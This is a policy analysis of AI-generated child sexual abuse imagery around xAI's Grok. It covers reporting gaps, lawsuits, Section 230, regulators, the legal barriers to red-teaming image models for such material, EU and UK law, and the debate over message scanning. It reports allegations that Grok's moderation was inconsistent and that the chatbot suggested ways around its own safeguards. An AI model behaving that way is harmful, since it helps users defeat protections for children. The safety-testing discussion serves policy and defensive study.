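xAI doesn't dispute that its reports had gaps. Fernández (2026), who handles its government relations in the Americas, told the Senate that NCMEC had raised the missing details in late 2025. By 10 January xAI had sent fuller reports on 28,255 users. It had also rebuilt its software so that every report in 2026 would include IP addresses, along with names, email addresses and phone numbers where it had them. The letter was part of the wider Senate inquiry that also covered Amazon's training-data reports.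 NCMEC's own view in April was that xAI had improved but could still do better, as Grassley (2026) told Musk.

The word "initially" therefore matters in Oregon's claim, because the new details probably made many of the old reports usable, though nobody has published how many. The details also came late, so if an early report concerned a child who was still being abused, police may have waited months for information that xAI could have sent at the start.

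xAI's two totals for 2026 conflict. It gave the Senate a figure of more than 127,000 in April, then told a Texas court in July that it had made 73,604 reports that year. A running total can't fall, so xAI must have counted different things in the two documents. The April figure may include the reports that xAI resubmitted in January, or the July figure may leave out duplicates or cover fewer products. Neither document explains the difference, and until xAI does, neither figure is a sound basis for judging how much abuse it found.

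Oregon cites the combined reports from xAI and X Corp., the company that runs the social network, as evidence that Grok's safeguards failed. These reports rose by 88% between December and January, as image editing spread on X. The increase is consistent with Oregon's argument but can't establish it, because X Corp. also reports ordinary uploads that have nothing to do with Grok. Even if xAI had sent all 127,000 of its reports in January, X Corp. would still have sent more than 90,000 that month. Resubmitted reports may also have added to the January total, and a company under public attack is likely to look harder for abuse.

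In its July complaint, xAI also states that it had suspended 52,222 accounts in 2026 and that its reports had led to at least 244 arrests. That is about one arrest for every 300 reports, or 0.3%, well below the estimates of 5% to 7.6% for reports that reach American task forces. The comparison is unfair to xAI because an investigation can take a year, several reports may concern one person, and many users live outside the United States. The arrest count is the company's own, from a document meant to show that it takes abuse seriously, but some of the arrests are on public record, including cases in South Carolina. Each may have stopped someone who was also a danger to children offline.

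A report can still lack information that police need, according to one victim's lawsuit. A woman in Wyoming, one of several plaintiffs using the name Jane Doe, says that her stepfather took a photo of her at age 11 and used Grok to make more than 7,000 abusive images from it. xAI sent NCMEC a tip in February 2026. The suit says that the tip contained only the original photo, and that xAI did not respond when police asked for the generated images and for IP address information that would have quickly identified the stepfather. If that is true, it is hard to reconcile with the company's assurance to the Senate about every report sent in 2026. These remain allegations, which Techdirt quotes from coverage of the case.

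### Who is responsible for the picture

Grok's users and its developer both contribute to what it produces, whereas Apple has no part in making the pictures people store on iCloud. Several courts now have to decide how to divide responsibility between Grok's users and its developer.

A woman filed the first of the victims' cases within weeks, on 23 January 2026, asking a federal court in California to let her sue on behalf of everyone in her position. Her *Class Action Complaint* (2026) treats Grok as a product that undresses women and girls. By November, SpaceX faced more than a dozen suits from people who said that Grok had produced sexual images of them, some as minors, according to Claims Journal's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk’s SpaceX* (2026). One proposed class action also claims that xAI trained Grok on the chatbot's own abusive outputs, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child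 Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. If this is true, xAI was adding to its training data the kind of material that other developers try to remove.

Governments have relied on consumer protection law instead. The City of Baltimore (2026) sued in March, and on 23 November Virginia and Oregon became the first states to sue. They argue that the companies misled the public about how safe Grok was. Oregon also says xAI neglected what it considers standard industry precautions, including proper red-teaming before release, filters on prompts and outputs, and tests by outsiders. Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation.

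Virginia's complaint also cites Grok's published system prompt, the standing instructions that guide its answers. According to the state, the prompt told the model to "assume good intent" and advised that words suggesting youth did not necessarily mean a person was underage. The state's investigators found that Grok's moderation was inconsistent and that the chatbot even suggested ways around it. If a court accepts this, the company would find it harder to blame only the people who got past its safeguards.

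The company made its main public defence in a statement issued on the day of the suits. It said that the people responsible had deliberately broken its terms and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". It also said that it had promptly tightened those safeguards, that classifiers check every prompt before an image is generated and every output afterwards, and that it notifies police. However, the statement describes the system in November, while the suits are largely about the previous winter.

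The company makes a different argument in Britain, where Jess Asato, a member of parliament, is suing over sexualised pictures that users made of her. It says that obviously fictitious content can't breach anyone's privacy. That argument may have some force for a plainly absurd picture, but it is weaker for a realistic one, which can humiliate someone even when viewers know that software made it.

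xAI has also taken a user to court. In July it sued a South Carolina man whom police had arrested earlier in the year on charges of sexually exploiting minors. It is thought to be the first case that an AI company has brought against a user over its own system's output, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*. xAI relies on a clause in its terms under which users must cover the company's losses from their misuse, and wants the man to pay for lawsuits that his alleged victims bring against it. By November it had sued at least one other person.

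The clause can at most determine who pays in the end. A victim never agreed to xAI's terms, so a contract between the company and its user can't take away the victim's claim. A man facing prison is also unlikely to have the money. The suit may still deter others, and it supports xAI's wider argument that the person who types the request is the real author of the picture.

#### Does Section 230 protect a generator?

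Under Section 230, the law that ended the California case against Apple, an online service is not the publisher or speaker of information supplied by *another* "information content provider". The law defines a provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A company that helps to create a picture may therefore count as one of its providers, in which case Section 230 would not protect the company from liability for that picture.

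In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit held that a website loses its protection from liability for user content if it contributes materially to what makes that content unlawful. When a user uploads an innocent portrait and Grok returns a sexualised one, the model has added the unlawful part. On X, Grok's own account also posts the result, so it is difficult to describe the picture as another person's post. The company's best reply would be that Grok is a neutral tool, like a photo editor, and that the user supplies both the photo and the idea. Courts have accepted similar arguments, but for websites that merely arrange what users submit.

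Section 230 is a much weaker defence for xAI as the maker of an image than it was for Apple as the owner of a storage service. X Corp. has a better claim to protection when a user makes a picture in the separate app and later uploads it to the network. The two states have partly avoided the question by suing over what the companies said about their safeguards, since those statements were the companies' own. Section 230 also gives no protection against federal criminal charges, including those over CSAM.

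### Two regulators without a verdict

The British communications regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal investigation a week later. Ofcom (2026) welcomed X's new measures on 15 January but kept the case open. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

Eleven months on, Ofcom has not said whether X broke the law, and has yet to issue the provisional decision that must come before any fine. In a 14 October update to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties to protect people from illegal content, such as CSAM and intimate images shared without consent. It has set aside its questions about children's access for now. Ofcom had found that some account holders could see pornography without proving they were adults, a fault that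 X fixed and that Ofcom said was not directly related to the reports about Grok.

Ofcom's investigation concerns X, not Grok as a whole. Britain's Online Safety Act covers a chatbot only if it lets users interact with one another, searches the web or produces pornography, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*. The law applies more easily to a sexualised image posted on X than to the same image made in a private chat, although a stepfather or classmate making such images of a child may prefer the private chat.

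The European Commission opened its own case early in 2026 under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. On 3 December, the day after an EU ban on "nudifying" tools took effect, Vergnolle described the outcome as still undecided. She found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok, although it was built into the network. One report rated the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item". She also cites internal documents, reported by *The Washington Post*, which suggest that Grok's safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025.

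If the Commission agrees with Vergnolle that Grok belonged in those reports, it could penalise X for failing to look for the danger before launch, without deciding who authored any particular picture. X couldn't answer that complaint by detecting misuse afterwards, however many users it later reported.

### What an earlier restriction could have prevented

Reporting gave police names they would not otherwise have had and led to at least 244 arrests, a substantial result, but it did much less for the people in the pictures. On X, the harm begins when the altered picture appears under someone's post, where friends and strangers can copy it, and even a report sent a minute later does not undo that.

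The study by Fontana and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much suspending accounts could achieve. The 1,526 confirmed cases involved 839 users, 170 of whom accounted for more than half. Nine people made about a fifth of the requests, or about 34 each. If X had suspended every account immediately after its first case, and nobody had opened a new one, it would have prevented 687 cases, or 45%. Only a refusal could have stopped the other 839 pictures, which were each user's first in the sample. The true share prevented by suspensions could be higher, because the researchers saw only a sample of conversations and some apparent first-time users had probably done it before.

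Refusing these requests would also have done little harm to lawful users. Only 57 of the 1,526 requests came from people who claimed to be altering a picture of themselves. Some of the other requesters may have had consent, and a working filter would have blocked some harmless edits that the study didn't count, such as a shop's pictures of swimwear. Still, these losses are far smaller than those from refusing to depict children at all.

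The timing of restrictions also mattered. At the CCDH's average rate, Grok produced about 2,100 sexualised images a day that appeared to show children. A fully effective block introduced at the start of 3 January, when the complaints were already public, would have prevented about 12,700 of the estimated 23,000 by the end of 8 January. A block in place at launch could have prevented nearly all of them. These figures are upper limits, because the pace varied from day to day, later tests found that xAI's actual measures let some images through, and the CCDH couldn't say how many of the images were edits of real photos. But an earlier block appears to have been feasible, since xAI introduced its restriction within about two weeks of the surge, its separate app already made it harder to use real photos, and its competitors were refusing such requests.

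The Wyoming lawsuit alleges that the stepfather chose Grok because it was less restrictive than its rivals, so if Grok had been stricter, he might just have used an open-weight model instead. But if xAI had blocked his first abusive request and also sent his details to NCMEC, police could have had their lead before he made any of the 7,000 images.

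## The legal bar on testing what a model can make

Oregon's lawsuit faults xAI for not properly red-teaming Grok, or deliberately trying to make it fail, before release. Developers can do this directly for most kinds of harmful picture. OpenAI, for example, measured how well its Images 2.0 checks work by generating hundreds of forbidden pictures. Doing the same for CSAM would be a crime in the United States, so a company that relies on restricting what its model can make can't directly measure whether those restrictions prevent CSAM.

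### Who may handle the material

Kale and colleagues summarise what US law generally allows:

| | General public | AI developers and providers | Reporting hotlines, such as NCMEC | Police |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access CSAM | No | No, with narrow exceptions | Yes | Yes |
| Access hashes of it | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Train software on it | No | No, with narrow exceptions | Yes | Yes |
| Generate it | No | No | No | Yes |

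One possible exception covers abuse images that a company finds on its own service. In some cases, the company may convert them into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a picture's content, and train a detector on those. For direct access to the images, it needs to partner with a hotline or the police, and this slows the work. David Rust-Smith, an engineer at Thorn, says in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) that when a model performs badly, his team has to wait for feedback from partners who are allowed to store and view the files.

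A partnership with a hotline can help a company build a detector but not test a generator, because even NCMEC is not allowed to generate CSAM. Police are allowed to, but Kale and colleagues note that they may lack the money or expertise. Other sensitive data rarely causes this problem. The law also restricts access to medical records, for example, but researchers can test a system with fake ones.

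### Wholly synthetic images in US law

The table simplifies the law on generation, because US courts distinguish between images of real children and images of children who don't exist. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment's protection of free speech does not cover sexual images of real children, because making them involves abusing a child and circulating them prolongs the harm. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the Court allowed states to ban possession of such images, even at home.

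Congress then extended the federal ban to computer-generated images that only appeared to show a minor. The Supreme Court struck that extension down in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), because the law reached images that involved no real child and were not obscene. The court did not rule on images made by altering innocent pictures of real children, but said these were closer to the images in *Ferber*.

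Congress responded in 2003 with section 1466A of title 18, which covers any visual depiction of a minor in sexually explicit conduct if it is obscene, whether or not the child exists. A work is obscene if it meets all three parts of a test from 1973:

- The average person, applying community standards, would find that it appeals to a prurient interest in sex.
- It shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way.
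- It lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

The leading case on AI images under this law is against Steven Anderegg, a software engineer. Prosecutors allege he used Stable Diffusion on his own laptop to make obscene images of children and sent some to a minor on Instagram. Meta reported the messages to NCMEC in October 2023. The government accepts that the images show no real child. It charged him with producing, distributing and possessing them, and with sending obscene material to a minor.

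On 25 August 2026 the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal of the possession charge, according to the opinion in Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026). The court relied on *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), which protects people who merely have obscene material in their own homes. The other three charges remain.

The government had argued that offenders could use synthetic images to groom children, that the images normalise abuse and make real cases harder to prove, and that banning them would shrink the market for real CSAM. The judges replied that the Supreme Court had rejected all these arguments in 2002. That decision left room for evidence of a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" between synthetic images and the abuse of children, but the government offered none, and the judges found the research they reviewed inconclusive. Better evidence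 on whether such images lead to offending could therefore change the law.

Two of the three judges added that they would welcome guidance from the Supreme Court. They pointed out that the images are now almost indistinguishable from photographs, and that a market for AI-generated images might increase demand for real ones to train models on.

The *Anderegg* ruling is narrow. The Eighth Circuit upheld a man's conviction for *receiving* obscene anime images of fictional children, according to Counsel Stack's *United States v. Eddie Seaton*. Most federal cases about AI-generated CSAM have involved altered pictures of real children, as Tech Policy Press' *Court Rules That Constitution Protects Private Possession of AI-Generated CSAM* notes, and the ruling doesn't protect those defendants.

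It doesn't help a company that wants to test its model either, because a test produces images, and the production charge against Anderegg still stands. A company's servers are also not a home. A wholly synthetic picture that isn't obscene would be lawful under the 2002 decision, but a tester can't know in advance whether the next picture will be obscene or will resemble a real child from the training data. The company could argue that the picture has scientific value, but few companies would want to put that question to a jury, and the obscenity test seems to concern the value of the work itself, not the reason someone made it.

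### What companies test instead

According to Kale and colleagues, some developers told researchers that they cope with the law by testing stand-ins for the forbidden content, while others said they avoid such testing altogether. The finding comes from interviews that Grossman, Pfefferkorn and a colleague at Stanford published in 2025.

Testers usually check instead whether the model can make sexual images of adults and, separately, whether it can make ordinary pictures of children. According to Thorn, a model that can do both can also combine them. Failure at either is reassuring, but the glasses experiments showed that a model can look safe until someone fine-tunes it or tries harder.

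The result is much less useful for a general-purpose model that makes both kinds of picture. It suggests that the danger exists but doesn't show how often an abusive request would succeed. It also can't show whether a safeguard meant to block only the combination works, because the result could be the same before and after the safeguard is added.

A direct test would answer these questions. The arithmetic from the concept-filtering tests can also set an upper limit on the success rate, but only if a company makes the attempts. If *n* independent attempts produce no forbidden picture, the tester can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 3/*n*. So 3,000 failed attempts would put the rate below about one in 1,000, at least for requests like those in the test.

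A company that avoids testing may first learn of a weakness from its users. The provider of a closed model can study the requests and pictures that its checks flag and then tighten its restrictions, but by then someone may already have made abusive images. The developer of an open-weight model can't tighten restrictions after release, so it has the most to gain from testing beforehand.

Companies also say little about what they do, even those that made the Safety by Design commitments. Anthropic told Mithani that its own experts test for child sexual exploitation material, but has not explained how. Mithani suggests that fear of legal consequences may explain the silence. Even Thorn does less of this research than it would like because its staff don't know which parts are legally risky.

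### Proposals to protect testers

Pfefferkorn wants Congress to pass a short, narrow law that would let AI companies, without fear of prosecution, test whether their models can produce CSAM. Arkansas law already exempts such testing, but a state can't protect anyone from federal charges.

She also considered three options that wouldn't need Congress. The Justice Department could publish a promise not to prosecute, as it did in 2022 for security researchers who break into computer systems in good faith. The president could issue an executive order. But a later administration could withdraw either one. The department could also make private agreements with individual companies, though it could hardly negotiate one with every developer.

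OpenAI made a similar request in April 2026. It asked states to protect good-faith safety research and red-teaming, and federal policymakers to work with the Justice Department to protect tests that involve images. OpenAI would benefit from this protection, but its proposal would exclude negligent, reckless or unlawful conduct. In July, Kale and colleagues were still asking policymakers to create a secure way for vetted institutions to test models.

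One objection is that a person who wants CSAM could claim to be testing a model. Pfefferkorn would therefore protect only people who work for an AI company or have a contract with it. That would exclude most impostors, but also outsiders such as the journalists and academics who found that Grok's safeguards still failed after January. The public would have to rely on testers chosen by the company that made the model.

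Testing could also harm the testers, because viewing CSAM can cause trauma, including post-traumatic stress disorder. Software can generate many of the test requests and blur the pictures, but Kale and colleagues argue that robust testing of image models still requires people, because offenders keep finding new, unusual requests that can defeat safeguards.

Testing can also create new abusive images. If a model produced CSAM in one of every 100 attempts, 3,000 attempts would create about 30 such images. Some might resemble a real child, and any of them could leak. A tester checking only whether the model could produce CSAM could stop at the first image, but measuring whether a new safeguard had halved the failure rate would require many more. A law could reduce the danger by requiring testers to use isolated computers and delete the images promptly.

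Pfefferkorn has also encountered an objection in Congress that big technology companies deserve punishment rather than help. A law could partly answer this objection by protecting companies when they test a model but not when they release one that failed. Companies might still hesitate to test, since victims could use a record of failed tests against them in court, much as plaintiffs used Apple's cancelled scanning plan against it.

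### Britain's authorised testers

The UK has chosen to approve testers individually. British law bans making or possessing AI-generated CSAM, so companies there faced much the same problem. In the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), the Home Office said that developers were "legally blocked" from testing for CSAM or faced significant legal risk if they did, and that they couldn't tell when their safeguards failed.

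Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) lets a minister create a defence for people the government authorises to test technology. They could investigate a model that someone may have built for abuse, or check whether an ordinary model could produce illegal material. The government first planned to cover only investigating abusive models. The final version also extends beyond CSAM to extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent.

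The section came into force on 29 June 2026, but the minister still has to make regulations, which Parliament must approve, and then authorise each tester. Until both steps are complete, someone who makes an illegal picture as a test has no defence under this section. The UK government's May factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), describes the power but names no authorised tester. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* says that AI developers and charities such as the IWF could be authorised.

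Individual approval deals with impostors better than a general exemption, because officials can check applicants before they make any pictures. It could also admit independent testers who have no contract with the developer. The government can set conditions, charge fees and withdraw permission, and the regulations can make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. But approval takes time, so a developer that wants to test a new model every few weeks will need a standing permission, not one for each test.

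The British scheme permits testing but doesn't require it, so a company can still choose not to find out what its model can make. Some campaigners said the plan did not go far enough, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*. A British authorisation also wouldn't protect an American company that ran the test in the United States. The company might be able to have a British tester run it and send back only the numbers, but its lawyers would have to decide whether commissioning the test was itself an offence.

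### Assessing a model without making pictures

A provider can learn something about its safeguards without generating any CSAM. Suppose a user types an abusive request. Let *a* be the chance that the prompt check misses it, *q* the chance that the model then produces an abusive picture, and *b* the chance that the output check misses that picture. The user's chance of receiving it is:

*a* × *q* × *b*

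The provider can estimate *a* by running written requests through the prompt check with the image generator disconnected. A hotline can help estimate *b* by running the output check on files it already holds. The provider can't measure *q*, but it can assume the worst case, in which the model always produces what the user wants. If the prompt check misses 20% of abusive requests and the output check misses 10% of abusive pictures, no more than 2% of abusive requests should succeed.

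That limit is only as accurate as the two estimates. Kale and colleagues caution that test requests may not resemble what offenders type, and the hotline's files may look different from the new model's pictures. The two checks may also tend to miss the same cases. The method fails completely for an open-weight model, because a user can switch off both checks. Then *a* and *b* are both 1, and the user's chance of success is *q*.

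Researchers are therefore looking for ways to estimate *q* by examining a model's internal workings. Software might examine a diffusion model's first steps and stop before anything recognisable appears. Another approach, mechanistic interpretability, looks for the parts of a model that represent particular concepts. It might reveal whether a model can connect children with sexual content. It could also find abilities that ordinary tests miss, such as the knowledge of bicycles that remained in models after researchers tried to erase it.

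None of this is ready for use. Kale and colleagues know of no research that uses interpretability to check whether models can make CSAM, and they describe assessment of video models as broadly unexplored. Methods for finding out whether a model was trained on abuse images don't yet avoid the legal problem, because they prompt the model to reproduce its training images.

Researchers can develop these methods on harmless combinations, such as blonde hair and glasses, and compare the predictions with real pictures. They can't make that comparison for CSAM, so someone with permission to generate it, which in the United States means the police, would have to confirm that a model that passed the new test couldn't produce it.

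## European and British law: bans on tools, permission to scan

The European Union deals with restriction and detection in separate laws. Since 2 December 2026 its AI Act has banned some AI systems that can produce CSAM. Other rules govern whether messaging services may scan users' messages for CSAM, and the EU's institutions are still negotiating the permanent version of those rules. Britain has made it a crime to build or possess a model designed for abuse, and its Online Safety Act covers some chatbots.

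### What the AI Act bans

The ban became part of the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus, an amendment meant mainly to simplify the Act and postpone some of its duties. The European Commission had not proposed the ban. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, and the European Parliament each added a version in spring 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) links the decision to the outcry over Grok. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, complains in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that lawmakers rushed the ban and bypassed the Act's procedure for reviewing its list of prohibited practices.

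The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) contains two prohibitions, one concerning realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person who has not explicitly consented, and the other concerning CSAM, including wholly synthetic material. The regulation takes its definition of CSAM from a 2011 directive, which the Council and Parliament provisionally agreed to update in June, according to EUbusiness' *Agreement on EU rules to combat child sexual abuse* (2026).

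Neither prohibition covers every sexualised picture. The first excludes partly nude pictures that don't reveal intimate parts, so a tool that only put women in bikinis would probably remain legal under it. The second depends on the directive, which covers sexually explicit conduct and depictions of a child's sexual organs for primarily sexual purposes. Many of the swimwear pictures that people complained about on X might therefore fall outside both.

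A company that offers an AI system in the EU breaks the ban in either of two cases:

- The system's purpose is to produce the prohibited material.
- The system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it without significant technical modification, and lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

The second case matters most for general-purpose image generators. Their safeguards must reliably prevent the material, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and the company must correct misuse that it observes or that others report. A company would therefore fall short if it let abusive pictures through, even if it reported the users, or if it blocked most requests but ignored complaints about the rest.

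The regulation's recitals, which explain its purpose but are not binding, suggest suitable measures, including cleaning training data, training models to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and detecting abuse. A company that keeps control of its system, for instance by running it through a website, might also track and report misuse, provided it respects privacy law. None of these measures is compulsory by itself. The recitals also state that the ban should not stop companies from developing a model's technical capabilities, so a developer could keep depictions of children in its training data if its other safeguards worked well enough.

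The ban is harder to apply to open-weight models, because brief fine-tuning undid most of the protection in the concept-filtering tests. If regulators consider such fine-tuning a significant technical modification, the original developer may not be responsible for what the altered model makes. Otherwise, few open image models could comply. The recitals say only that corrective measures should be reasonable for how a developer released the system, including as open source. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, five weeks after the ban took effect, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

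Companies also need evidence that their safeguards work. Under the recitals, measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the chance of abuse. The ban allows red-teaming where a member state's law already provides a defence for it, but doesn't create an EU-wide defence. An American company that can't legally generate CSAM at home may therefore have to rely on indirect evidence, such as separate tests of its prompt and output checks.

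### Who enforces the ban

The Commission's AI Office has sole responsibility for systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, with some exceptions, and for AI built into very large online platforms. ChatGPT falls into the first group, and Grok on X falls into both. National authorities handle most other cases, such as a small company that builds a "nudifying" app on someone else's model. They can ask the AI Office to investigate a system it oversees, and it must tell them within four months whether it will do so.

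The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). A company with a turnover of €10 billion could owe up to €700 million. For small and medium-sized companies, however, the limit is the *lower* of the two amounts. A nudifying business with a turnover of €2 million would face at most €140,000, although an order to withdraw the product could hurt it more. The AI Office can also impose daily penalties on companies that ignore its orders.

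Fines only work against companies that regulators can find. The day after the ban began, nine of the ten most popular nudifying websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge enforcement, but the sites' availability shows that their operators hadn't withdrawn voluntarily.

The Act also prohibits "deployers" from using an AI system to make the material, but that term excludes people using AI for personal, non-professional reasons. A teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate would instead be subject to national criminal law.

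A related duty took full effect the same day. Companies whose generators were on the EU market before August must now mark their output as AI-generated in a form that software can read.

### Permission to scan, and the gap

The ePrivacy Directive, an EU law from 2002, protects the confidentiality of electronic communications. It began to cover internet messaging and webmail in December 2020, which put companies' voluntary scanning of these services for CSAM in legal doubt. A temporary exemption in 2021 allowed companies to continue, and lawmakers later extended it to 3 April 2026.

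They did not agree on another extension in time. A Commission spokesman warned in March that the lapse would leave "a major legal gap", according to The Express Tribune's *EU worries over 'legal gap' on online child sex abuse* (2026). Governments gave final approval to a revived exemption only on 23 July, according to MLex's *Platforms set to regain EU legal basis for voluntary child abuse detection* (2026). By then, messaging companies had gone at least 111 days without this legal basis for scanning.

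During the gap, a company that automatically searched private messages risked breaking privacy law, while one that stopped searching might miss abuse it would previously have found. CSAM remained illegal, and companies could still act on what users reported to them. In the EU, a company needs explicit legal permission to search messages, and that permission can expire, whereas American law protects voluntary searches mainly by leaving companies free to make them.

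The new exemption, Regulation (EU) 2026/1881, runs until 3 April 2028 and excludes end-to-end encrypted messages. Citing the Commission, Reuter (2026) reports in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* that Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and the social app Yubo scan under the voluntary system.

### What is known about accuracy

The exemption is easier to justify if scanning finds many abusive messages and wrongly flags few innocent ones. The Commission has reviewed voluntary scanning, but a representative of Digitale Gesellschaft, a German civil liberties group that opposes general scanning, says the review gives no clear answer on whether mass scanning is proportionate. The anoni.net community reports this criticism in *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). An inconclusive review is a problem for supporters too, because they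 need to show that the intrusion is worth it.

Better figures may come soon. *Chat Control 2* (Alexandersson, 2026) reports that from 1 February 2027 companies that use the exemption must publish their number of hits, error rates and false positives, and that the Commission's overall evaluation is due in February 2028.

Those figures will be useful only if companies calculate them the same way. Suppose a service scans ten billion messages and flags one million, of which 200,000 are innocent. It could correctly report either that 20% of its flags were wrong or that it wrongly flagged 0.002% of all messages. The first figure is a better measure of the burden on reviewers and police, and the second of the risk to an ordinary user. Companies should also report error rates for hash matches and classifier flags separately, because the combined rate could be low even if the rate for new images is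 much higher.

Even complete statistics on flags would leave out the abuse the software missed. To estimate how much it missed, a company would have to test its detector on a representative set of known cases, or have people read a random sample of unflagged private messages. The second method would itself be a serious intrusion on privacy.

### Where "chat control" stands

In 2022 the Commission proposed a permanent law, the Regulation to Prevent and Combat Child Sexual Abuse, which critics call "chat control". Its original version would have let authorities order services to search for CSAM, even in encrypted messages. The latest dispute is mainly about whether companies may voluntarily scan everyone's unencrypted messages or only those of suspects.

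A German diplomatic cable of 18 November, which anoni.net summarises, describes these positions:

| | Known images | New images | Grooming | Specific users only, with prior approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least nine governments | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Several other governments | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Some other governments | Yes | No | No | No |
| European Parliament | Yes | No | No | Yes |

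Under Parliament's version, software would examine the messages of far fewer innocent people, but it would also find much less abuse material. Police or a company would need a reason to suspect someone before searching, but that suspicion often first comes from a hash match in an ordinary account. Scanning only for known images would also miss most newly made AI pictures, including a fake nude that a pupil sends to classmates.

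Talks in September ended without agreement on private chats, according to *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (Rudl, 2026). The negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave out encrypted messages altogether. But Reuter reports that Ireland, which holds the Council's presidency, has proposed that the rules on voluntary scanning no longer explicitly protect these messages, as a document leaked on 1 December shows. The next round of talks is due on 8 December. If it fails, the temporary exemption will continue to apply until April 2028.

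### The dispute over encrypted messages

Child-protection groups want a permanent law because each temporary one creates a new deadline. *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law* (O'Keeffe, 2026) reports that the IWF told the Irish government that children's safety is at risk unless the EU institutions agree without delay. The IWF also argues that matching known images is effective, already in use and compatible with privacy. A coalition of children's rights groups wants permission to scan for every form of abuse, including grooming, for which there may be no image to match.

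Their best argument for including encrypted services is that abusers can choose where to talk. If the law permits detection only on unencrypted services, a careful offender can use an encrypted one, where survivors cannot stop pictures of them from circulating. A child who is being groomed may also be too frightened or ashamed to report it, so waiting for a complaint can mean acting only after the abuse.

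Some of the evidence in the negotiations is less relevant to the case for scanning private messages than it seems. Spain's representative pointed out that civil society groups had found more than 1,000 abuse videos on TikTok. Since outsiders found them, the videos were presumably public, and TikTok could have looked for them without searching private messages.

More than 500 scientists signed a letter in September 2025 against an earlier draft. They argued that any detection on a user's device undermines the purpose of end-to-end encryption. They also warned that current detectors would produce unacceptably many false alarms and misses if used on hundreds of millions of people, according to *‘Danger to Democracy’* by Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the proposal. The signatories came from 34 countries and included the cryptographer Bart Preneel,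 according to Help Net Security's *Nearly 500 researchers urge EU to rethink controversial CSAM scanning proposal*. Nearly 600 scientists signed a new letter this December, according to Breyer's *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (2026).

The EU's data protection authorities raised similar concerns about the original proposal in a joint opinion of July 2022, warning that it could in practice lead to general scanning of nearly every kind of electronic communication. The German Bar Association also objects to voluntary scanning, arguing that a company's choice to search everyone's messages doesn't make the search lawful. It wants searches limited to specific suspects and ordered by a judge, with protection for conversations with lawyers.

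The two sides are partly talking about different technologies. The IWF's claim about effectiveness concerns known images, while the scientists' warning about errors is strongest for new images and grooming. Better classifiers could narrow that disagreement, but they would not settle the one about encryption, because even a perfect detector would have to run on the user's own device. Critics fear, as they did with Apple's withdrawn plan, that a later government could make the same software search for other material.

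### Which objections apply to a chatbot

A chatbot's provider is one of the two parties to the conversation and has to process a prompt to answer it, so checking the prompt for abuse doesn't usually involve breaking encryption or putting a scanner on the user's device. The exemption for messaging services probably doesn't matter here, since it concerns communication between people. General data protection law still applies, and the messaging rules apply if a user sends the finished picture to a friend through a messaging app.

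The objection about errors applies fully here, because detecting new AI pictures requires the kind of classifier that the scientists trust least. The concern about confidentiality applies partly, because people know that a chatbot's provider processes what they type but may not expect its staff to read it or send it to the police. Searching a chatbot conversation also directly affects fewer people, because the provider isn't examining a second person's messages.

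The fear that governments will widen the search may be stronger for chatbots. Apple would have had to install new software on every phone, but chatbot providers already have classifiers for many kinds of prohibited requests. A government that wanted reports about political speech would only need to change which flags providers had to pass on.

Most of these objections apply more to reporting than to refusal. This is one reason a legislature might require providers to restrict their tools but let them report misuse only under stricter conditions, roughly as the EU now does.

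### Britain: abusive models and chatbots

The UK's Crime and Policing Act 2026, which also provides for authorised testing, makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply an AI tool made or adapted to produce CSAM. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The Act became law in spring 2026, but its parts start on different dates, and the offence applies only to acts committed once it is in force.

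The British offence reaches some people whom the EU's ban does not. Someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model at home to produce CSAM, or merely keeps a copy that another person altered, can commit it without generating any images, so police don't have to wait until the model has been used. They must show what the model is for, which may be easy if its name or description refers to abuse, but much harder if it is an unlabelled file of weights.

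The offence does little about a general-purpose generator with weak safeguards, because nobody made that tool for abuse. The Online Safety Act could apply instead, with duties that depend on what the chatbot does:

- If users can share content with one another, the provider must assess the risk of illegal material, take proportionate steps against it and remove it quickly once aware of it.
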